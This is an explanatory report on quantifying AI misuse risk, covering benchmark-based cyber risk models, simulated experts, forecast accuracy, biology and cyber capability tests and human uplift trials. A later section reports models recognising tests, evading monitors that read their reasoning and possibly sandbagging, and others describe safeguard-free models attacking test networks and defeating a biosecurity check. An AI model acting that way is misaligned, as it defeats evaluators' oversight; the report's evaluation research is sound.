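The curve is reliable only to the extent that a model's performance on the benchmark tasks predicts how much it would help with the crime. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which is how many attacks begin, so the experts had to guess how persuasive a model is from its skill with code. The curve also stops at the hardest task, so an assessor can't distinguish a model that solves every task from a stronger one. If the testers failed to draw out a model's full ability, every estimate that relies on the score will be too low.

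The companion study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. It estimated the risk with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. With the 2025 models, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and rose most for the amateur's fraud. Otherwise, the estimates did not show weak attackers consistently gaining more than strong ones. In some scenarios AI raised the estimated risk mainly by adding attackers, and in others mainly by improving their chances of success or increasing the damage.

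The estimated risk fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. One reason was an argument that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other was an artefact of the calculation, because the new estimates had narrower ranges than the baseline ones, which cut off high values and lowered the average. The lower estimate for espionage therefore doesn't justify concluding that AI reduces that risk.

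### Simulated experts

Most of these estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part had time for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked the model to answer as five different imaginary experts. One human specialist then looked through the model's answers for implausible values.

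On the one scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. These inputs are multiplied together, so the gap in total risk was much larger. In places, the human experts expected AI to increase risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. If the humans were right, the simulated results for the other eight scenarios may be far too low, but nobody knows the true values, so we can't tell which group was closer.

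Both groups made mistakes that the final figures don't show. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable model, which makes no sense when that model can do everything the other can. One human's estimate for an attacker with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average should usually have been less sure of them, but some gave ranges as narrow as everyone else's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think comparisons within and between scenarios can help to set priorities.

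Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that nobody had validated the use of simulated experts, but many wanted to test it because people who understand both AI and a field such as virology are scarce and expensive. Language models have also become better forecasters since SaferAI's study. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a firm that employs superforecasters, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores in the comparison date from 2024.

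That dispute matters less here because risk models depend on conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do well. For example, a risk model needs an estimate of how often gangs would succeed if they had an AI model that could solve this task.

Assessors can also skip the steps and ask experts about the outcome directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) reports a small survey about a capability that would help attackers build self-spreading malicious programs (worms). The median estimated chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed the capability was widely available. Such a survey is quick, but when two respondents disagree, it is hard to tell which step they disagree about.

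### How accurate the forecasts have been

Experts rarely learn whether their risk estimates were right, because the events they assess are rare. A 2025 trial by the non-profit Active Site allowed such a check. It tested whether novices could complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of novices who would complete all three tasks, and reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

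| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected too much from both the AI models and the novices. The virologists' forecast for the internet-only group was more than four times too high, an error that has nothing to do with AI. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was at first. The groups of forecasters were small, so the ranking of superforecasters above virologists is tentative.

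The trial is also weaker evidence about AI's effect than the table suggests, because so few novices succeeded in either group. Active Site estimates that AI could plausibly multiply an average novice's success rate by anywhere from 0.69 to 2.4. The overall forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of about 2.25, which is within that range. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted ratio between them.

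The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised the novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. An increase to roughly double their original estimate is reasonable, given that laboratory skill is only one part of the path to an outbreak.

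Other panels have produced much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Much of the difference could come from the questions, so the two percentages should not be compared without their definitions. In the 2026 paper, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, the period was five years instead of one, and each area covered many kinds of event.

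Forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd judges that it did so in September 2026.

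There are exceptions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment so far.

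Those economic forecasts may help explain why the two errors run in opposite directions. Todd's questions mostly concern what models can do, while Active Site measured what beginners could achieve with them. According to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices still had to ask useful questions, recognise bad advice and carry out the procedures by hand, which may be why models helped them less than such a score would have led people to expect. About 40% of participants never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

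Underestimating progress has different causes. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that many forecasts in Todd's own article split the difference between the old trend and the new one. The new trend did continue. Superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial and did worst on AI progress. Both results would make sense if they tend to expect the future to resemble the past, because that expectation helps in predicting how novices will do in a laboratory but leads to underestimates when a technology is speeding up.

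An assessor who uses a benchmark curve can predict a high score too late and, in the same estimate, expect too much harm from it. These errors partly offset each other, but only by luck. It is safer to judge the two separately, updating the score forecast whenever a new model comes out and the harm estimate whenever a trial with human users finishes.

### The charge of false precision

A figure such as $150 million looks like a measurement even when it is mostly guesswork, and officials may forget the range that came with it. Ziosi and colleagues warn of "premature closure around simplified risk scores" and find little guidance on how to present estimates without losing the uncertainty. Forgetting the range is more dangerous if regulators attach consequences to the number. They could do so under *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which uses SaferAI's method to propose limits on expected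 harm that would apply across companies.

Defenders of quantification reply that they aim for accuracy rather than precision. *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says* reports that Jack Jones, who designed a widely used model of cyber risk, told banks to do the same and "get over this notion of precision". A range of $60 million to $600 million that contains the true figure is more useful than a confident estimate of $150 million that is wrong. Vague words also involve guesswork. If two experts agree that a model "significantly" raises the risk, one may mean by 20% and the other tenfold. Numbers would expose the disagreement, and comparing the separate inputs to each estimate would show where it lies.

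Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and the annual figures barely change, its makers have to explain why. This is a good argument, but it requires somebody to observe the outcome, and attackers rarely publish their failures and many victims keep quiet. AI models and defences also change while the data come in, so a steady level of damage could mean that the AI model was harmless or that hospitals improved their security. One remedy the researchers suggest is to record predictions before trials with human users, as the forecasters did for Active Site. Another is to look for effects too large to miss. One of their risk models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, which security companies should be able to detect.

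The defence therefore holds best for numbers that come with ranges and that somebody will later check. It also holds for comparisons, such as which step of an attack contributes most to the risk, because an error that affects every step equally does not change the comparison.

### Imagining the event before pricing it

Numerical risk estimates omit any harms that the threat model leaves out. SaferAI chose its nine scenarios partly for their historical prevalence, which is sensible for a forecast of the next twelve months but risky for anything longer. An estimate based only on recorded losses implicitly assigns zero expected loss to every unprecedented disaster. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet.

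One approach divides the work between two groups. The first writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, including their causes and the points where somebody might have intervened. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, then judge how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process starts again with new stories. Over time, the stories cover more events that nobody had imagined before, so people can at least argue about how probable they are.

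Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the stories to be independent of the underwriters who set the odds. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable, so writers who also set the odds would probably overestimate them. A separate underwriter can use the same details to find where the story would fail, so the process may reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected ones.

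Terrorism insurance offers a precedent. A US government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive material over part of Atlanta, with the time, place and wind direction specified. The insurers did not have to estimate how likely the attack was. The precedent therefore supports only the easier half of the proposal, which is estimating losses. Underwriters have no special knowledge of the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster, and they would probably have to rely on the same scarce experts as SaferAI.

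A writer might imagine a gang using one flaw to lock the records of 300 hospitals on the same weekend. At $2 million each, the damage would be $600 million. An underwriter would reject that figure because it assumes that each hospital can send its patients to a neighbour, which may be locked too.

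## Tests of what the model can do

Many numerical risk estimates start from a model's score on a test, so they depend on what that test measured. In the tests covered here, the model works without a human user. It may answer a fixed set of questions, respond to experts who try to draw out dangerous material, or act as an agent, using software tools over many steps to complete a task. Trials in which people work with a model measure something different.

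### Biology: from questions to experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments. In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on it. The questions are hard even for experts, who scored only 21.1% on the 107 that need no images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model.

In a threat model, this test applies to the step where someone needs to find out why their experiment failed. It provides no evidence about whether that person could get the materials, do the work by hand or spread the result. The questions also leave out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score indicates relevant knowledge but not the ability to carry out a whole attack.

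Models now outscore experts on knowledge tests, so the tests no longer give the some reassurance they gave when an attacker could learn more from a specialist than from a chatbot. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, covers a model that OpenAI gave to selected organisations in June 2026. The model scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge tests. It scored about 54% on the virology test without its coding-agent software, so higher scores are still possible, but they would only widen models' existing lead over experts.

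Testers responded first with harder questions. One of SecureBio's four tests covers niche facts that only a handful of specialists worldwide know, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it. Testers also gave models tasks to carry out. SecureBio had agents design proteins, write code for a laboratory robot and, in a test called ReproBAIT, rebuild published biological AI tools. Results on these tasks provide evidence about the planning and computer work in a threat model, which come before anyone handles a sample. In April 2026 SecureBio had found another model's results on agent tasks strong but less conclusive than its results on questions. This may be partly because SecureBio compares answers to questions with those of PhD-level experts, but mostly compares agents with other models or with the tools they are trying to reproduce.

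OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for "High" and "Critical" biological capability. These are two of the capability thresholds that OpenAI sets in advance, and it requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. A model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model GPT-6.2 Sol as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

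Several of the card's newer tests resemble research more than an examination. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them:

- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have learned the answers from published papers.
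- In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents a method for a prediction problem in computational biology. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and its novelty separately.
- In a test by Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms, including recovering from its own mistakes.

Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench help show whether a model could help someone develop a new danger, which tests of existing knowledge miss. The Sequitur test covers carrying out the work, but it assumes an advanced and well-equipped facility, so it is more informative about a state programme than about a novice with little equipment. OpenAI does not yet have a figure for what score on this test would be worrying. The newer tests can still distinguish between strong models, but an assessor may not know how to act on the scores. Bio-Probe is also so small that a few unusual experiments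 could change its result considerably.

### Expert red-teaming

A fixed test covers only the questions its designers thought of. Red-teamers can follow up a surprising answer, change direction and notice a danger nobody had listed. They usually work with what testers call a "railfree" model, a version without the public model's filters and learned refusals.

OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra would reveal non-public sensitive information about existing and new biological threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or new threats. This finding applies to the earliest step of a threat model, where the attacker chooses what to attempt. It is reassuring about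 amateurs who ask vague questions, but a microbiologist who knows what to ask might get more from the same model.

SecureBio's own scientists asked GPT-5.6 Sol highly technical questions. They found it gave even experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications), although a person still had to make up for its limited judgement. The two exercises involved different models and different imagined users, so they don't conflict. Red-teaming has no fixed human baseline, and its results depend heavily on who is asking and how long they have. Outsiders also can't check much of it. OpenAI kept the details of the pandemic experts' work secret because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas, and governments have the same reason to keep their classified tests private.

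Testers often have little time as well. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside assessor, received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on 13 November, four days before the public release. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. It also found that an early version, with its outer filters disabled, rarely refused requests for help getting round a biosecurity check. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time.

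### Cyber: from puzzles to networks

In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and use it to retrieve hidden text. The results help assess the step in the hospital example where the gang needs a working exploit. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), no model could complete any expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

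The human baseline for these challenges is the time an expert would need to complete them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses this measure to estimate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for the best models, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

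These times are approximate. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the others. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and few people have been timed on those.

Short challenges also don't test whether a model can join steps together. The security company Irregular explains in *CyScenarioBench* that a model may do well on single tasks but fail when it has to put them in order or recover from its own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk of a real operation. It seems more natural to conclude that they overestimate it, since a model that can do each step but can't combine them looks more dangerous in such tests than it is.

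To test the whole sequence, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model attacks in stages. The results help assess the step in which an intruder spreads from one machine to the rest. Claude Mythos Preview took over one range, a 32-step network called The Last Ones, in 3 of its first 10 attempts. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. A later version of the same model beat Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6.

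### Zero Energy

Both of those networks were weakly defended. AISI spent five months designing and securing a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network represents a company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and its only objective is to gain administrative control of the research systems.

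AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

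Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds against this network. If its true success rate were 78% or lower, a perfect record would occur at most about one time in 20. But AISI tested only one network of this kind, and repeating the attack doesn't show how the model would do against a different one.

The test conditions further limit the inference. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that AISI disclosed. The right-hand column gives their likely effect on a comparison with a real attack.

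| Condition in the test | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Automatic protection on the machines, but no person or AI responding to the intrusion | Makes the test easier. Over 15 hours, an alert security team would have many chances to notice. |
| A setup error gave the models access to protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines | Makes the test easier, and leaves little evidence about getting in from outside. |
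| Some built-in Windows protections off, and updates only from before September 2026 | Makes the test easier than a fully protected and updated network. |
| A small network with no cloud services, real users or clutter of old systems | Unclear. Cloud security tools were missing, but so were careless staff and forgotten machines. |
| Safeguards against cyber misuse switched off | Shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. |
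| No human steering the attack, and limits on budget and tools | Makes the test harder. A skilled partner or better tools might improve the results. |

The result therefore doesn't establish that either model could break into a well-run company from the internet. But it does give us less reason to be confident that careful configuration would stop a model even if nobody were watching. For the hospitals in the earlier example, good settings alone now look less dependable, and a night-time monitoring service looks more valuable.

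Testing a model without safeguards makes sense when the aim is to measure its ability, because someone who stole the model or got round its refusals would be using a similar version. How many people could do this depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of real attackers who would succeed.

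Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. This finding and AISI's can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because "hardened" has no common definition and the two organisations built different targets. In Irregular's short challenges, GPT-6 Astra improved unevenly on GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for Sol, but the two were almost level on avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. Zero Energy had nobody on duty to detect an intruder, so a model could win there with only modest skill at avoiding detection.

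The definition of "hardened" also affects OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI considers a model Critical for cyber if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI considers its results support for that rating. The results fit the second condition better than the first, since the models received only an objective and devised new techniques. However, the setup error weakens the claim that the models carried out the attacks from start to finish.

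### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, training or time. If they do too little, a low score may reflect the test more than the model's ability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at AISI, found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the effect can be large. They tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, letting the models work for longer, summarise earlier work when their context filled up, and submit more than one answer.

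The tests measured effort in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score on FrontierMath, the hard mathematics benchmark. On a medical benchmark, going far beyond the usual budget added almost nothing. In cybersecurity, all ten models tested on capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, one had stalled at a low level and the other was already completing most of the steps.

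If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, so testing every generation with the same small budget can make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. In a threat model, the high-budget scores are relevant to states and other well-funded attackers, and the low-budget scores to everyone else. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy cost $168 a run, which even a small criminal gang could afford if it could get the model without its safeguards.

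Repeated attempts also help more when models get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and by 9 points when they didn't. The models got this kind of feedback in the cyber tests, which is fairly realistic because an intruder usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked. Someone growing a virus may wait days for an ambiguous result, so a biology test with instant feedback would give a model more help than laboratory work does.

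Refusals can also lower a score. In SecureBio's protein-design test, the safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the highest-level planning steps, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. Testers can solve this by using a version without safeguards, but only if the developer provides one. An attacker may also combine models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how one model saved time and money by building on an intrusion that a different model had begun. A test of a single model starting from nothing would miss this.

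OpenAI runs its capability tests at a model's maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". That term is too strong, because better tools, more attempts or further training might all improve the result. McFadyen and colleagues describe the performance they got with simple methods as a lower bound. Readers can judge a result for themselves only if developers publish the budget, tools and number of attempts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 and recommended more openness where reporting was still limited.

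### When the model recognises the test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Developers often look in a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, so finding none may become less reassuring.

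Even if a model recognised the exercise, the successes on Zero Energy would still count, because a model can't fake control of a network. A low score is more ambiguous. A model that had learned in training that strong performance leads to restrictions might deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for this by varying how obviously artificial a task is, or by training the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score rises more than so little practice should allow.

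Recognizing a test can also help a model without cheating. A model that knows a puzzle has a solution will keep looking for it, while a real intruder may be wasting time on a system with no usable flaw. AISI's decision not to plant a route into Zero Energy reduced this advantage, although a model might still assume that somebody had built the network to be beaten.

The problem is worse for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request. A model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested may not behave well with a customer. In a simulated attack, a model may instead be more willing to attack than it would be in reality, because it believes that nobody will suffer. Results from a cyber range are therefore much better evidence of what a model can do than of what it would choose to do.

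### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. AISI's short cyber challenges have almost reached that point. The longest would take an expert about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time. The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because they otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can manage. The limit keeps the trend measurable, but the results understate what the models can do.

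A perfect score can also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model may have learned about them in training. Either way, an assessor who relied on the 100% would have overestimated how well the model handles unfamiliar software.

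A capability test is reassuring mainly when the model fails it. If a harm requires a skill that the model plainly lacks, even after serious efforts to elicit it, the assessor can make a rule-out, a finding that the evidence is good enough to place the model below a capability threshold. If the model passes, the assessor can no longer make that argument, but passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because an attacker needs more than that one skill. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 it used similar reasoning about GPT-6 Astra before release, saying that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber.

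Testers can build harder tests, but models are beating them sooner. After models beat the Zero Energy range on its first use, Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A typical run took less than two days on a network that had taken five months to build.

### From a test to the world

In one of SecureBio's tests, an agent tries to defeat a biosecurity check run by software. A railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in the large majority of attempts. But the method it found was already known, and SecureBio judged that it would be inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out. The score was accurate, but it was little help in estimating how many people would try the method or get any further with it.

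In the invented figures for the hospital example, the gang's chances at the four steps were 10%, 50%, 50% and 80%, so it succeeded in 2% of attempts. Suppose a model scores 100% on tests of building exploits and of spreading through a network. If those scores carried over perfectly to the hospital, the gang would succeed in 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 40% of attempts. If staff watching the network still stopped half of the intruders, the rate would be 20%. An assessor can't tell from AISI's 12 successful runs which figure to use, because nobody was watching Zero Energy.

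## Trials of what people can do with the model

A trial with human users measures uplift directly. In the hospital example, an assessor could give a model to half of a group of amateur hackers and compare how many in each half break into a copy of a hospital's network. The result would reflect the model's skill and also users' mistakes, such as asking the wrong question, trusting a bad answer or giving up. Tests of the model alone leave out those mistakes.

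### How an uplift trial works

The organisers recruit people who resemble the threat actor in the profile, then randomly assign some of them to use the model. If people chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick the model, and the organisers could mistake that advantage for uplift. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly, although in a small trial one group can still get more of the able people by chance.

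The control group, who work without the model, can usually search the web but not use a chatbot, so the organisers also have to block AI summaries in search results. Comparison with an internet-only group shows how much AI helps in total. It shows much less about the marginal risk of one more model, because attackers could already be using older ones. To estimate that risk more closely, organisers would have to give the control group the best model already available to the public. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline has the advantage of capturing the accumulated increase, even if each model helps only slightly more than the last.

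Organisers also need to define success in advance, or they could later pick whichever result looks most striking. In biology the easiest measure is a written plan that experts grade, and early trials used it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two from 2024. OpenAI's trial, with 100 participants, found at most a mild gain in accuracy from GPT-4, and RAND's trial found no statistically significant difference in how viable the attack plans were. (A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, usually less than 5% of the time.) But a plan can read well and fail in practice, so a more demanding trial has participants do the work.

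### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of hands-on work is the Active Site trial that forecasters had tried to predict, which ran from June to August 2025. The team recruited 153 adults around Boston, none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more than a random member of the public.

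All participants first had four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

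The participants worked alone on five tasks with harmless materials. Three core tasks represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included things they did not need. Participants could try as often as they liked. Two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before handing them to the assessors, so the assessors did not know whose work they were judging.

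The last column of the table gives the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Chance if models made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 76% |
| Growing cells (one of the core tasks) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 5.9% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

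On the main measure, the models made no detectable difference. They may have helped people to grow cells, and those who had models succeeded about six days sooner. The figure for regular attenders would normally count as significant, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests because it leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and they may have differed between the groups. The team also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests have almost a one-in-five chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck.

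The model group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, but it does suggest that models helped people get started.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping, while participants without them became more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, possibly because watching somebody handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

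### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If three more people in the model group had completed them, the completion rates would have been 9.1% with models and 6.6% without, and many readers would have concluded that AI helps. That difference, like the actual one, could easily have been due to chance.

Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, so it is very unlikely that 27% of such novices could have finished with the models of mid-2025, as the median forecaster expected, or 40%, as the organisers assumed when they planned the trial.

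The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The organisers had aimed for 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. But the tasks proved much harder, and only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. At that rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%.

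The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is about 85%. The team designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimate relies heavily on the easier tasks because so few people succeeded at the harder ones. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right for the models of that summer.

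A bigger trial would help, but it would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had. Organisers could instead allow more time or choose easier tasks, so that more people succeed. They could also make partial progress the main measure, though it is further from the harm the assessor cares about.

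The trial may also overstate or understate how well novices would do in a real attempt. Participants did not have to buy anything, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or combine the steps into one project. But they could not study at home or ask a friend, had to stop after eight weeks, and were paid volunteers who may have lacked a real attacker's determination.

### Novices at a computer

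Models seem to help novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to design problems that could take 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (range 2.63 to 6.87). Scale AI, where several of the researchers work, reports that the gaps were largest on longer and more complex tasks.

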